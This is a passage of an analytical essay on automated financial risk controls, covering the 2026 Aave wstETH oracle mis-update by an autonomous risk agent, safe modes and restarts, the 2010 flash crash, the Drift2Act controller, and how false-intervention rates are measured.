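DeXposure-Claw only advises, but a system at the lending protocol Aave had authority to change live settings. It sent two mismatched numbers, and liquidators took about $26 million of collateral from borrowers whose loans were sound. Chaos Labs, which ran the software, explained the error the same day in *Post-Mortem*.

The collateral was wstETH. People who deposit ether, the Ethereum blockchain's currency, to help run the network can receive a token called stETH in return. wstETH is a version of stETH that gains value as the deposit earns rewards. By March 2026 one wstETH was worth about 1.23 stETH, and the rate was rising by less than 0.1% a week.

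Aave caps this exchange rate, because an attacker who managed to inflate it could borrow against value that didn't exist. The cap grows over time from a reference point called a snapshot:

cap = snapshot ratio × (1 + allowed yearly growth × years since the snapshot)

Aave then values the collateral at the live rate or the cap, whichever is lower. If the snapshot is old, the cap can drift far above the live rate and leave room for an attack. *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles*, a proposal to Aave's token holders, therefore called for "autonomous agents" to refresh the snapshots used by CAPO, the capping system. Goverland's *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents* describes the layer that carries out the agents' updates, including the blockchain program's own checks on delays and numerical limits.

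The wstETH snapshot was more than a year old and had a ratio of 1.1572. The software calculated a new ratio of 1.2282, the exchange rate seven days earlier. But the blockchain program allowed the ratio to rise by only 3% every three days, so the new ratio was 1.1919. The timestamp had no such limit, and the software set it to seven days earlier as planned.

| | Intended update | Actual update |
|---|---|---|
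| Snapshot ratio | 1.2282 | 1.1919 |
| Snapshot age | 7 days | 7 days |
| Resulting cap | About 1.230 | About 1.194 |
| Live exchange rate | About 1.229 | About 1.229 |

The formula added one week's growth to a ratio of 1.1919, but at the pace wstETH had been growing, that ratio was roughly ten months old. The resulting cap was below the live rate, so Aave valued wstETH about 2.85% too low.

According to Rekt's *Aave*, the update was submitted at 11:46 UTC. Another program executed it one block later, about 12 seconds on Ethereum, without human review. *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* states that Aave's Core and Prime markets share the wstETH price feed, so the single update affected both.

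A collateral price 2.85% lower reduces a health factor from 1.02 to 0.99, which is low enough for liquidation. Borrowers using Aave's "E-Mode" were the most exposed. E-Mode allows larger loans when the prices of the collateral and the borrowed asset normally move together, so many of its users keep only a small margin above the liquidation threshold. Liquidators took 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts.

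In the wstETH liquidations on Aave, roughly 499 ether went to liquidators and Aave's fees, worth about $1 million at the prices the reported figures imply. About 382 ether of this came from buying wstETH at the wrong price, and the rest from liquidation bonuses and fees. This total is a better measure of the damage than the combined $26 million loss reported in The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026), which is the value of the collateral that changed hands and doesn't subtract the debt that the liquidations paid off.

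To prevent further damage, Chaos Labs cut the limit on borrowing wstETH to 1 token in both markets and corrected the snapshot by hand. Aave recovered 141.5 ether through refunds from BuilderNet, a service that assembles Ethereum blocks, and planned to use it to compensate the borrowers. Its treasury was to cover the remainder, up to 345 ether. *Post-Mortem* stresses that Aave had no bad debt, meaning that no loan was left with too little collateral. But bad debt measures lenders' losses, and it was the borrowers who lost money in this incident.

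### Which check would have caught it

Each number looked acceptable alone, so most of the usual checks would have let the update through.

| Check | Would the update have passed? |
|---|---|
| The ratio rises by no more than 3% | Yes, because the software had already reduced the increase to 3% |
| The snapshot is recent | Yes, because its timestamp was seven days old |
| The ratio isn't above the live rate | Yes, because 1.1919 is below 1.229 |
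| The estimate is certain enough | Yes, because the calculation involved no forecast |
| The resulting price doesn't jump | No, because it fell 2.85% at once |
| The resulting cap is above the live rate | No, because 1.194 is below 1.229 |

A freshness check would have made things worse. The old snapshot was more than a year out of date, but its timestamp showed this, so the formula allowed for enough growth to keep the cap above the live rate. The new snapshot looked fresh but was wrong. If the software had sent the same ratio of 1.1919 with a timestamp a little over four months old, the cap would have been high enough and nobody would have lost anything.

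The limit of 3% every three days was a safety control meant to contain bad updates, but here it cut a good update in half. A follow-up to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* says that this could happen only because the snapshot had not been refreshed for so long. The ratio needed to rise by 6.1%, whereas wstETH normally gains 0.06% to 0.08% in a week. At 3% a time, reaching the target would have taken three updates over at least six days. In any such system, when a limit reduces one value, the software has to recalculate every other value that depends on it or reject the whole update.

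The simplest test would have been to compare the resulting cap with the live rate. *Post-Mortem* (2026), by Aave's other risk adviser, LlamaRisk, makes the same point. It describes the failure as deterministic and reproducible, and says that running the update on a copy of the live blockchain would have exposed it before it took effect. This was also the agent's first update, when a trial run was most clearly worthwhile.

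A human reviewer might have caught the error, depending on what they saw. The update consisted of a ratio of 1.1919 and a Unix timestamp of 1772535647 (3 March 2026), neither of which looks suspicious. The reviewer would probably have noticed a warning that the new cap was 2.85% below the live rate, but software that can produce that warning can also block the update.

Testing the price itself is more contentious. Aave users suggested a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations after an abnormal fall in the exchange rate. Chaos Labs objected that the cap sometimes has to be below the live rate to reject a manipulated price, and a pause might interfere with that. This objection has some force against a rule that runs all the time, but much less against a test that runs only when software changes the cap. Such a test still relies on the live rate, so an attacker who had just inflated the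 rate could cause the test to reject a correct cap. Comparing the cap with the average rate over the past week would reduce that risk, with almost no loss of accuracy for a token whose rate grows as slowly as wstETH's.

The two advisers disagree about the cause. Chaos Labs blames a gap between the software that calculated the update and the blockchain program that applied it, and denies any flaw in the basic design. LlamaRisk blames the software that calculated the update, because the 3% limit was fixed and public and the software should have respected it. LlamaRisk had an interest in saying so, since it was asking for the power to co-sign updates, but its argument is still stronger on this point. However, the blockchain program could also have rejected a pair of values that produced a cap below the market.

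Two weeks earlier, LlamaRisk had reported trouble with another automated control on Aave, which adjusted how steeply interest rates rise when borrowers have taken nearly all of the available funds. During a surge in borrowing in February, it lowered the setting when it should have raised it, and the setting stayed below its published minimum for more than 125 hours. Comparing the setting with that minimum would have caught the breach. Outsiders could see the updates but not the code that produced them, so LlamaRisk could not check in advance what the software would do.

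### What changed afterwards

Chaos Labs planned to calculate a timestamp that matched whatever ratio the blockchain program would accept. It also planned to reject any update whose cap would fall below the current rate plus an allowance for growth, and to call in people when a correction needed too many steps. These measures address the fault that occurred, but LlamaRisk wanted a broader review of each agent before it received authority, to work out what would happen if the agent sent the most extreme update its limits allowed. Such a review is useful because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen this particular mismatch.

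Within a month Chaos Labs had announced that it was leaving Aave, and in *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (7 April 2026), LlamaRisk promised to take over its work. The *Orderly Transition and Offboarding Plan for Chaos Labs* provided for turning off the automated oracles for supply caps, borrowing caps, interest rates and one class of token prices, and for having people set these values by hand in the meantime. LlamaRisk later reported that every manual change needed signatures from both itself and Aave Labs, the company that develops the protocol. Some of the automation may return. According to The Defiant's *Aave Proposes Protocol-Wide Risk Framework After KelpDAO Exploit*, LlamaRisk has since proposed a new price oracle for that class of tokens, built on Chainlink's software, and a risk standard for the whole protocol.

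Requiring two signatures would probably have stopped the 10 March update if both signers had compared the cap with the live rate. But manual control can fail through neglect. Nobody had refreshed the wstETH snapshot for more than a year before the agent's first update, and that delay created the 6.1% gap that the agent then mishandled.

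## What a system does in safe mode and how it returns to normal

When Aave turned off its automated oracles and had people set the values by hand, it moved to a fallback state, a restricted mode for when normal operation cannot be trusted. Aave had a written plan for the change. A trading system may have to switch within milliseconds, so its designers need to choose the fallback state before anything goes wrong.

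### The possible fallback states

| State | What it protects against | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Advise only | Harmful actions by an unreliable system | Anything that needs action before a person responds |
| Accept only orders that reduce positions | Taking on more risk | The firm, if its record of its positions is wrong |
| Keep the last good parameters | A bad update | Anyone who relies on the old values after the market has moved |
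| Switch to a simple rule | Errors in a complex model | Cases for which the rule is too crude |
| Cancel all orders | Trades at out-of-date prices | Existing positions, which lose any hedges still waiting to trade |
| Halt trading | Trades at badly wrong prices | Anyone who needs to trade to reduce risk |
| Hand over to a person | Mistakes that come from missing context | Anything urgent, and much more if the person is out of practice |

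DeXposure-Claw's safe mode is close to the advise-only state because it withholds the two strongest kinds of ticket. A system can also combine states. For example, a kill switch can cancel a firm's open orders but still allow new orders that reduce risk.

A system that accepts only orders that reduce positions needs accurate records of those positions. Suppose a firm's records show that it is short 1,000 shares, meaning that it has sold shares it will have to buy back. But a purchase of 3,000 shares went unrecorded during an outage, so the firm actually owns 2,000. The software would accept an order to buy 1,000 more because the order appears to close the short position, and the firm would end up with 3,000.

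Stored values become unsafe to use at different speeds. A limit on order size may be usable for weeks, while a share price may be useless after a few seconds. Each value therefore needs its own expiry time, and the designers have to decide what happens when it expires. A simple fallback rule also needs regular testing, because it may go unused for years before it is needed. Knight Capital lost heavily after running code that had not been tested for years.

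### Fail-open and fail-closed

A control that can't make its check fails open if it lets actions through and fails closed if it blocks them. Citigroup's check for duplicate orders failed open when a bug switched it off. Its check on the total value of a basket fell between the two, because without a price it only displayed a warning that the trader could override.

A control that fails closed blocks more sound orders when its data is less reliable. If its price feed is down for 1% of the trading day, it will block about 1% of sound orders. The firm can compare the cost of blocking those orders with the loss from letting a bad order through, as with any other false intervention.

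The right choice also depends on the action. FIA wants trading systems to block orders when incoming market data look wrong, but it never wants message-rate limits to block cancellations. The same system should therefore fail closed for new orders and fail open for cancellations. In decentralised lending, the choice determines who bears the risk. If a protocol blocks liquidations when it has no reliable price, it protects borrowers from having sound loans liquidated, but lenders may be left with collateral worth less than the debt.

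The terms "fail open" and "fail closed" can be confusing when a control's job is to intervene. If a drawdown halt can't read the account's value, "fail closed" could mean that the halt stops trading or that it does nothing. It's safer for designers to specify what happens to each type of action (new orders, cancellations, hedges and liquidations).

### A market maker that stops quoting

For example, a market maker has just bought 10,000 shares at $50 each. It normally offsets such purchases by selling stock-index futures. The share price falls 4%, and the firm's software goes into safe mode, cancels its quotes and blocks new orders.

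The firm still owns the shares, now worth $480,000, and another 5% fall would cost it $24,000. If it could sell $400,000 of futures before that fall, and they also fell 5%, it would gain $20,000 on them and lose only $4,000 in total. Safe mode has protected the firm from buying more shares, but it has also blocked this hedge.

A rule that accepts only position-reducing orders might not help. If the software checks each product separately, it will reject the futures sale, because the firm holds no futures and selling them would open a new position. To treat the sale as a hedge, the software has to calculate exposure across products. That calculation depends on the shares and futures continuing to move together, which is least certain in a crisis.

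Other traders who planned to sell to this market maker have to find another buyer, probably at a lower price. This hardly matters when one firm stops quoting, but on 6 May 2010 many stopped at about the same time.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, completed that September by the CFTC (the futures regulator) with SEC staff, reconstructs what happened.

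At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It therefore sold faster when other traders passed the same contracts back and forth faster.

High-frequency traders, whose programs may hold a position for only seconds, bought some of the contracts and then began to sell. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Waiting buy orders in the E-mini market had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to rise.

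A second collapse was under way in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after large price moves, so that people could check that the data were right and that the firm's positions and losses were within its limits. Some firms came back with wider gaps between their buying and selling prices, some traded in smaller amounts, and others withdrew from the market. Orders to sell at any price then reached the few quotes that were left, some as low as a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before.

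Each firm had a good reason to pause, because a sudden crash looks much like a broken price feed, and a firm that keeps trading on bad data can lose a lot of money. But each time a check for abnormal prices made a firm stop quoting, prices became more erratic, which made the remaining systems more likely to stop too.

### What is established and what is disputed

The times, prices and volumes come from trading records. It's harder to know how much of the fall in liquidity came from automatic pauses, because firms also withdrew deliberately, and the staff relied partly on the firms' own explanations.

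The causes are more contested. WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain* reports that most participants at an industry conference doubted that a single sale of 75,000 contracts caused the crash. Their doubt alone isn't evidence, but in 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash with large sell orders that he meant to cancel. The 2010 findings hadn't mentioned these orders.

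*The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's detailed records of E-mini trading, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded as they had on 3–5 May, with high volumes and small positions. It cites a June 2010 survey in which over 80% of US retail financial advisers named reliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the day's volatility. The study's conclusion is compatible with the staff's account, because firms that never hold large positions can't absorb a very large sale, even if they trade as usual.

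Steve Grob of the software company Fidessa gave another explanation in FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options*. He said some market makers in futures stopped trading, so firms in the share market couldn't hedge and withdrew too. This is the market maker's problem from the earlier example, but across two markets. His explanation is plausible, but it was one person's account at a conference, and trading records from the E-mini don't suggest a general withdrawal by high-frequency firms.

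### Whether the five-second pause helped

CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, credited its automatic pause with helping the recovery. It pointed out that futures and shares had fallen almost together until the pause, after which futures stopped falling while shares kept dropping. This supports the claim somewhat, but CME was defending its own control. The pause also began at the day's lowest price, and a control that triggers only after an extreme fall may often precede a rebound that would have happened anyway.

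During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place, according to IFM (2011), an educational institute for the futures industry. The pause was meant to prevent stop-loss orders from setting off a chain of further sales. Five seconds was too short for most people to investigate anything, but it gave trading programs time to send new buy orders, which may be why such a short pause could work.

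*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) is a more systematic study of the pauses that US stock exchanges introduced after the crash. It compares changes in a group affected by the pause rule with changes in an unaffected group. The rule changed how traders behaved before a pause began. Pauses tended to interrupt price trends and help the market find an appropriate price, but they did not calm trading, so a firm shouldn't assume that conditions are normal when a pause ends.

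The right length for a pause is also uncertain. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that a committee advising the two regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. A long halt also has dangers. CME Group argued that if its futures market had been unavailable that afternoon, the share market might not have been able to handle all the trades people needed to reduce their risk. CME has a commercial interest in staying open, but its argument is reasonable.

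FIA's advice to block orders when market data look wrong is sensible for one firm but could produce another mass withdrawal if many firms follow it at once. Checking a second data source first would reduce this danger. If that source confirms that prices have fallen, the firm could quote smaller amounts with a wider gap between its buying and selling prices instead of withdrawing. An offer to buy 100 shares at $49 is less useful to sellers than an offer to buy 1,000 at $49.99, but it is far better than leaving them with a one-cent bid as the next available quote.

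### Drift2Act

The firms that paused in 2010 were reacting to prices, without direct evidence that their own programs had become less accurate. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, propose a controller called Drift2Act that hands over when it can no longer show that a model's error rate is acceptable. It repeats these steps:

1. It compares recent inputs with older ones and estimates whether the data have changed, and if so how. For instance, the inputs may look different, or the right answer for the same input may have changed.
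2. It picks a random sample of recent predictions and requests the right answers, known as labels.
3. It calculates the error rate in the sample and adds a margin for the uncertainty of sampling. The result is an upper bound on the error rate.
4. If the bound is within the target, the model keeps working. The controller may leave it alone, make a small correction or request more labels, depending on the expected benefit and cost.
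5. If the bound is above the target, the controller hands cases to a fallback such as human review. It also schedules a return to an earlier version of the model or, if it did that too recently, retraining.

The margin depends on the number of labels, n, and the permitted chance that the bound is wrong, δ:

margin = √[ln(π²n² ÷ 6δ) ÷ 2n]

Because the controller checks repeatedly, it divides an overall failure probability of 5% among all the checks. For check number t, the δ in the formula is 6 × 0.05 ÷ (π²t²). If the samples are random, there is at least a 95% chance that the bound holds at every check.

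Suppose the target error rate is 20%, as in the paper's experiments, and the controller samples 400 predictions.

| | Errors in the sample | Margin | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 20 (5%) | 14.1 points | 19.1% | Keep working |
| First check | 30 (7.5%) | 14.1 points | 21.6% | Hand over |
| 1,000th check | 20 (5%) | 19.3 points | 24.3% | Hand over |

The controller hands over a model at the 1,000th check even though the same observed error rate passed the first check. By this formula, a model with no observed errors would need 180 labels to pass the first check and 371 to pass the 1,000th. The guarantee therefore requires many labels. If there are too few, the margin widens and a handover becomes more likely, which is the cautious outcome.

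Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller only on images: hospital tissue slides, pictures in different artistic styles, and small photographs with artificial changes. They counted a violation each time the error rate on the cases the model kept was above 20%.

| Violations | Alarm only | Controller without the bound | Controller with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 46 | 7 | 0 |
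| Artistic styles | 63 | 11 | 1 |
| Altered photographs | 52 | 8 | 0 |

These results don't fit the paper's own definitions. On the tissue slides, the full controller had no violations, which means the error rate never left the target, yet it is reported to have taken 62 steps to bring the rate back within the target. The costs are also puzzling. One comparison method adapted the model at every step, at a cost of 1 unit each time, and its total was 58 units, which implies no more than 58 steps. But the alarm-only method took 210 steps to recover on the same images. The researchers may have counted some of these quantities differently from the way they describe, and until that is clear the size of the improvement is uncertain.

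The method would be harder to use in markets because labels there arrive late or never. Shu and colleagues judged DeXposure-Claw's recommendations over four weeks. If labels took that long, Drift2Act would calculate its bound from predictions at least four weeks old, so a model that had already begun to fail could still pass the check.

A blocked order has no outcome to use as a label. If a firm samples only the orders it allowed, the sample is no longer random across all the system's decisions, and the guarantee doesn't apply to blocked orders. Labels for typing errors are easier to get, because the firm can ask the trader within minutes whether the number was wrong. The method is therefore better suited to checking for typing errors than to forecasting a crisis.

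### When to leave safe mode

Drift2Act hands over control and takes it back at the same 20% target. It has waiting periods after retraining or restoring an old model, but none before it resumes making predictions. If its bound moves between 19% and 21%, it will keep switching control back and forth.

Separate thresholds for entering and leaving safe mode reduce this flickering. Suppose a system enters safe mode when its data-health score falls below 0.70, and five successive scores are 0.71, 0.69, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.73. With a single threshold, it changes state four times. If it can leave only at 0.80 or above, it changes once and stays in safe mode. However, it may remain restricted after the fault has gone, so a firm needs to choose the gap between the thresholds based on how much the score varies in normal conditions.

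A waiting period adds protection if each new check provides new information. If a faulty system has a 10% chance of passing a check by luck, it has a 0.1% chance of passing three independent checks in a row. But if all three use the same frozen price, the second and third add no protection. So the system should wait for fresh data as well as for time to pass.

Some futures exchanges restore their normal daily price limits only after prices meet a set condition. FIA describes contracts whose limit widens after the settlement price (the closing price) reaches it. The wider limit stays in place until a later settlement price falls back inside the original range, rather than resetting automatically the next morning.

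### Checking positions and reopening

Before a firm restarts, it has to find out which of its orders are still in the market, because cancel-on-disconnect may not have removed them all. FIA calls cancel-on-disconnect a "best-effort attempt", and a firm that loses one of three connections will still have orders from the other two. If a customer loses contact with its broker while the broker stays connected to the exchange, the exchange may not detect any problem, and the customer usually has to ask the broker to cancel the orders by hand.

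FIA recommends that exchanges provide a separate way to view and cancel orders. A major network failure at the firm could disable that too, but staff at the broker may be able to confirm which orders are open. The firm should also discard any orders that its own software queued during the outage, because they were based on old prices.

The firm next reconciles its positions by comparing its own records with the exchange's drop copy of completed trades. In the earlier example, this would have revealed the missing purchase of 3,000 shares before the software made the position worse. The comparison needs to cover every exchange and broker the firm uses, because a position at one may be hedged at another. It should come before the firm recalculates its remaining limits, which depend on accurate positions.

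A firm can then restart in stages. It might first run the software without letting it send orders and compare its decisions with what staff would do, then allow small orders, and later restore the full limits. This takes longer but reduces the loss if the repair was wrong. Knight's attempted repair activated the fault on seven more servers at once. Trying the change on one server with a low limit would have put much less money at risk.

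An exchange has to bring all its traders back together, and can use an auction to do it. Suppose buyers want 300 shares at up to $51 and another 200 at up to $50, while sellers offer 200 shares at $49 or more and 300 at $50 or more. All 500 shares can trade at $50, but only 300 can at $51 and only 200 at $49, so the exchange reopens at $50. FIA suggests publishing the likely price or the imbalance between buyers and sellers in advance, which may attract traders to the side short of orders.

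### Who may restart, and who can take over

FIA suggests that both the trader and the person responsible for risk be able to operate a firm's kill switch. But if a broker has used its own switch to stop a customer, the customer should not be able to undo it. FIA also wants exchanges to register which staff may use these controls and to warn them of the consequences before they use them.

It makes sense to let more people stop a system than restart it, because an unnecessary stop means missing some trades and perhaps a hedge, while a premature restart can cause the same fault again. Whoever authorises the restart should see the results of the reconciliation and know what caused the stop, and preferably shouldn't be the trader who is losing money while the system is off. The firm also needs somebody with that authority on every shift. Otherwise a fault that takes ten minutes to repair at night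 could keep the system down until morning, with its positions unhedged.

Staff who are supposed to take over may get little practice. If a system enters safe mode once a year and ten people take equal turns on duty, each will handle it about once a decade. Knight's technology team and the London Metal Exchange's Hong Kong team were both unprepared for their crises.

Staff can practise with regular drills, in which they replay data from a past crisis and decide which orders to cancel, which positions to hedge and when to restart. They can also run part of the business by hand in a quiet market, with small limits. Dai and colleagues list recoverability as a property an autonomous system needs, and a firm can measure it in a drill by timing how long staff take to get from the first alert to a reconciled restart. The drills should include the people who cover holidays and night shifts, such as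 the desk that missed the alerts at Citigroup.

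## What a false-intervention rate measures

A drill can show how long recovery takes, but not how often a system intervenes without good reason in ordinary use. The usual measure of that is a false-intervention rate (FIR). DeXposure-Claw and Drift2Act both report one, but the two rates measure different things.

### Two formulas with one name

Suppose 20 of 1,000 trading periods need an intervention. A system intervenes in 18 of them and in 5% of the other 980, which makes 49 false interventions.

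| | Intervention needed | Intervention not needed |
|---|---|---|
| The system intervened | A = 18 | B = 49 |
| The system did not intervene | C = 2 | D = 931 |

For DeXposure-Claw, Shu and colleagues divide the false interventions by all interventions. This is the false share of interventions:

false share = B ÷ (A + B) = 49 ÷ 67 = 73%

For Drift2Act, Lamaakal and colleagues look only at time steps in which the model's error rate was already below its target, and calculate how often the controller intervened anyway. This is the intervention rate in safe periods:

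rate in safe periods = B ÷ (B + D) = 49 ÷ 980 = 5%

Both figures are correct. The false share is the chance that a given halt was unnecessary, which a supervisor needs to know when looking at one that has just happened. A trader about to send an ordinary order needs the rate in safe periods, which is the chance that the system will stop a sound order.

The definition can shift even within one paper. In a table caption, Lamaakal and colleagues describe their rate as a fraction of time steps, without limiting these to the safe ones. By that definition, the rate in the example would be 49 ÷ 1,000, or 4.9%. The difference is small here, but if half of all periods were dangerous, the same system would have a false-intervention rate of 5% measured over safe periods and 2.5% measured over all periods.

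Statisticians call the false share a false discovery rate and the rate in safe periods a false positive rate. Economists who study crisis warnings sometimes call the false positive rate the "share of false alarms", which sounds more like the false discovery rate.

### How the base rate changes the false share

The base rate is how often the condition that calls for intervention occurs. It's 2% in the example, so there are 49 safe periods for every dangerous one. Even a small error rate in the safe periods can therefore produce more false interventions than correct ones. The next table shows the same system at different base rates, over 10,000 periods.

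| Periods that need an intervention | Correct interventions | False interventions | Rate in safe periods | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,800 | 400 | 5% | 18% |
| 200 (2%) | 180 | 490 | 5% | 73% |
| 20 (0.2%) | 18 | 499 | 5% | 97% |

If b is the base rate, d the fraction of dangerous periods that the system catches and f its rate in safe periods, then:

false share = f × (1 − b) ÷ [f × (1 − b) + d × b]

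A developer who tests a system mostly on past crises will therefore report a much lower false share than its users will see in a quiet year. The rate in safe periods carries over better from one market to another, but not perfectly, because a system that watches for large price moves will probably make more mistakes in volatile safe periods than in calm ones.

A low rate can still produce many false interventions when volume is high. At Robinhood's volume of nearly 30 million AI-agent transactions a day, a check that wrongly blocked 0.01% of sound orders would stop about 3,000 of them daily. If one order in a million contained a serious mistake, and the same check caught 27 of the roughly 30 such orders each day, about 99% of its blocks would be wrong. For half of its blocks to be correct, it would have to wrongly block fewer than one sound order in a million.

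The check might still be worth having. If a false block costs $10 and a missed error costs $10,000, the false blocks cost $30,000 a day and the correct ones save $270,000. As the cost threshold implies, a control can pay for itself even when most of its interventions are false, if missed errors are expensive enough.

### Systems that seldom intervene

If a system never intervenes, the share of its interventions that are false is undefined (0 ÷ 0). Its rate of false interventions in safe periods is 0%, but it misses all 20 dangerous periods.

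This happened with DeXposure-Claw, where three of the five versions that wrote tickets never recommended an intervention in the 29 test weeks. In their main results, Shu and colleagues mark the rate for these versions as not applicable and warn that it is no safety guarantee. But some of their appendix tables give a rate of 0.000 for systems that made no interventions. In one test on badly damaged data, safe mode blocked every intervention, and the reported rate fell from 0.510 to 0.000. Blocking them may well have been right, but the lower rate doesn't mean that the system's recommendations had improved. The useful figure is the number of interventions, which fell from 57 to none.

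The average weekly false-intervention rate depends on how researchers treat weeks without interventions. Suppose a system intervenes in 10 weeks out of 20, and 80% of its interventions in each of those 10 weeks are false. The average is 80% if the researchers leave out the other weeks and 40% if they score them as zero. Averaging by week also gives a week with one intervention as much weight as a week with nine. If the single intervention is false and the other nine are correct, the average of the two weekly rates is 50%, although only one intervention in ten was false.

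A system can also have a low false-intervention rate in safe periods and still provide poor protection. In Drift2Act's tests on images, the system with the lowest rate had by far the most violations of the error target.

| | Alarm only | Adapt the model at every step | Drift2Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported rate, tissue slides | 5% | 82% | 10% |
| Reported rate, artistic styles | 6% | 85% | 13% |
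| Reported rate, altered photographs | 4% | 80% | 9% |
| Violations, in the same order | 46, 63, 52 | 3, 6, 4 | 0, 1, 0 |

The alarm has the lowest false-intervention rate, but the comparison makes sense only when violations are considered too, and Drift2Act looks best on the two measures together.

However, the exact percentages are hard to trust. The alarm-only system takes no action except logging, so its rate should be zero unless Lamaakal and colleagues counted its alarms as interventions. The system that adapts at every step intervenes in every safe step, so its rate should be 100%, not 82%. Under the caption's wording, 82% would mean that 18% of steps were unsafe, but three violations make up 18% only if the whole test lasted about 17 steps. Another system retrained its model once every 1,200 steps, yet its reported rate was at least 20% on all three sets of images. Perhaps the researchers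 counted every step during retraining, but they don't say so.

### What to count, and by what standard

One mistake can lead to many interventions. When the Citigroup trader entered the wrong basket in 2022, hard blocks stopped 58 orders. Suppose the firm's controls had also blocked 20 sound orders that year, each on a different day. The false-intervention rate would be 26% if each order were counted (20 of 78), but 95% if the trader's mistake were counted as a single episode (20 of 21). Counting orders is more useful for estimating the loss that the blocks prevented, while counting episodes is more useful for estimating how often staff will be interrupted for nothing.

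The rate in safe periods also depends on how long a period is. If an exchange wrongly halts a stock once a day, its rate is 100% by day, about 0.26% by minute (a US trading day has 390 minutes), and about 0.004% by second. Using shorter periods increases the number in which nothing happened, which makes the same control look better. The false share avoids this problem because it leaves out periods in which the system did nothing.

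DeXposure-Claw counts false interventions by target, meaning each protocol named in a ticket. If a ticket recommends reducing exposure to three protocols and one of them turns out to be safe, the false share is one third. Counting by ticket would require a rule for whether one wrong target makes the whole ticket false.

The false-intervention rate depends just as much on the standard for a needed intervention. Shu and colleagues treat an intervention as correct if the protocol is among the 5% that lose the most exposure, in dollars, over the next four weeks. They chose dollars because ranking by percentage would fill the list with tiny protocols. But a recommendation to avoid a $5 million protocol then counts as false even if the protocol collapses completely, as long as enough larger ones lose more than $5 million. Some protocols also make the top 5% even in a quiet month, so an intervention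 can count as needed when nothing serious has happened.

Drift2Act counts an intervention as false if the error rate is below the target when the controller acts. If the target is 20% and the controller acts when the error rate is 18% and rising, the intervention counts as false, although acting early may have been sensible.

Judging interventions by later events has the opposite weakness, because a successful intervention can remove the evidence that it was needed. If an authority persuades lenders to cut their exposure and the protocol then survives, the original warning looks mistaken. This problem didn't affect DeXposure-Claw's test, which used past data that nobody had acted on, but it would affect a live system.

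### Unequal costs and small samples

A false-intervention rate usually gives every mistake the same weight. Drift2Act assigns a cost of 0.4 units to asking people to label eight predictions and 12 to retraining the model, but each counts as one intervention. Lamaakal and colleagues therefore report a second rate for the most disruptive actions, retraining and returning to an earlier model. The system that adapts at every step scores zero on this measure, and Drift2Act scores 1% or 2%. A trading firm could similarly report soft blocks, hard blocks and halts separately, or add up the dollar cost of its false interventions.

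Small samples add another difficulty. In the original example, the false share of 73% rests on 67 interventions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 83%. The system caught 18 of 20 dangerous periods, and the interval for that rate is wider, from 68% to 99%. The rate of false interventions in safe periods is the most precise of the three, at 3.7% to 6.6%, because there were 980 safe periods. Dangerous periods are rare, so a test nearly always measures missed interventions less precisely than false ones. Even if none of a system's first ten interventions was false, its underlying false share could plausibly be as high as 31%.

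These intervals assume that each case is independent, but a single bad data feed can cause a dozen false interventions in one afternoon. Shu and colleagues partly handle this by resampling whole weeks, which keeps all the interventions from one week together. They draw 29 weeks at random from their 29 test weeks, allowing repeats, and recalculate the rate. They do this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results. This method doesn't account for links between weeks, which must exist because each week's recommendations are judged on the following four weeks, so neighbouring weeks share most of their outcomes.

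### Two measures from research on financial crises

Economists faced the same problem when they tried to predict currency and banking crises. In the late 1990s, Graciela Kaminsky, Carmen Reinhart and their colleagues judged each warning indicator by a noise-to-signal ratio, which divides the rate of false signals in safe periods by the rate of correct signals in dangerous ones:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B ÷ (B + D)] ÷ [A ÷ (A + C)]

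For the example system, this ratio is 5% ÷ 90%, or 0.056. An indicator that gave signals at random would score 1, so a score below 1 means the indicator provides some information. But a very cautious system can have a very good ratio while missing almost every dangerous period. A system that caught 1 of the 20 dangerous periods and made 1 false intervention would score 0.020, better than the example system's 0.056.

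Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, argued that a ratio below 1 is necessary but not enough. They were testing 89 indicators of costly booms in share and property prices in 18 countries, and they wanted a measure that included how much a central bank minds each kind of error. They call this preference θ (theta), a number between 0 and 1. A high θ means that the bank mainly fears missing a crisis, and a low one means that it mainly fears a false alarm. The loss from using an indicator is then:

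loss = θ × C ÷ (A + C) + (1 − θ) × B ÷ (B + D)

The bank could also do without the indicator. If it never acted, it would miss every crisis and its loss would be θ. If it always acted, its loss would be 1 − θ. The indicator is useful only if it beats the better of these two policies:

usefulness = the smaller of θ and 1 − θ, minus the loss

The example system misses 10% of dangerous periods and intervenes in 5% of safe ones. With θ at 0.5, its loss is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, and its usefulness is 0.5 − 0.075 = 0.425. The next table compares four systems on the same 1,000 periods.

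| System | False share | Rate in safe periods | Noise-to-signal ratio | Usefulness at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example system | 73% | 5% | 0.056 | 0.425 |
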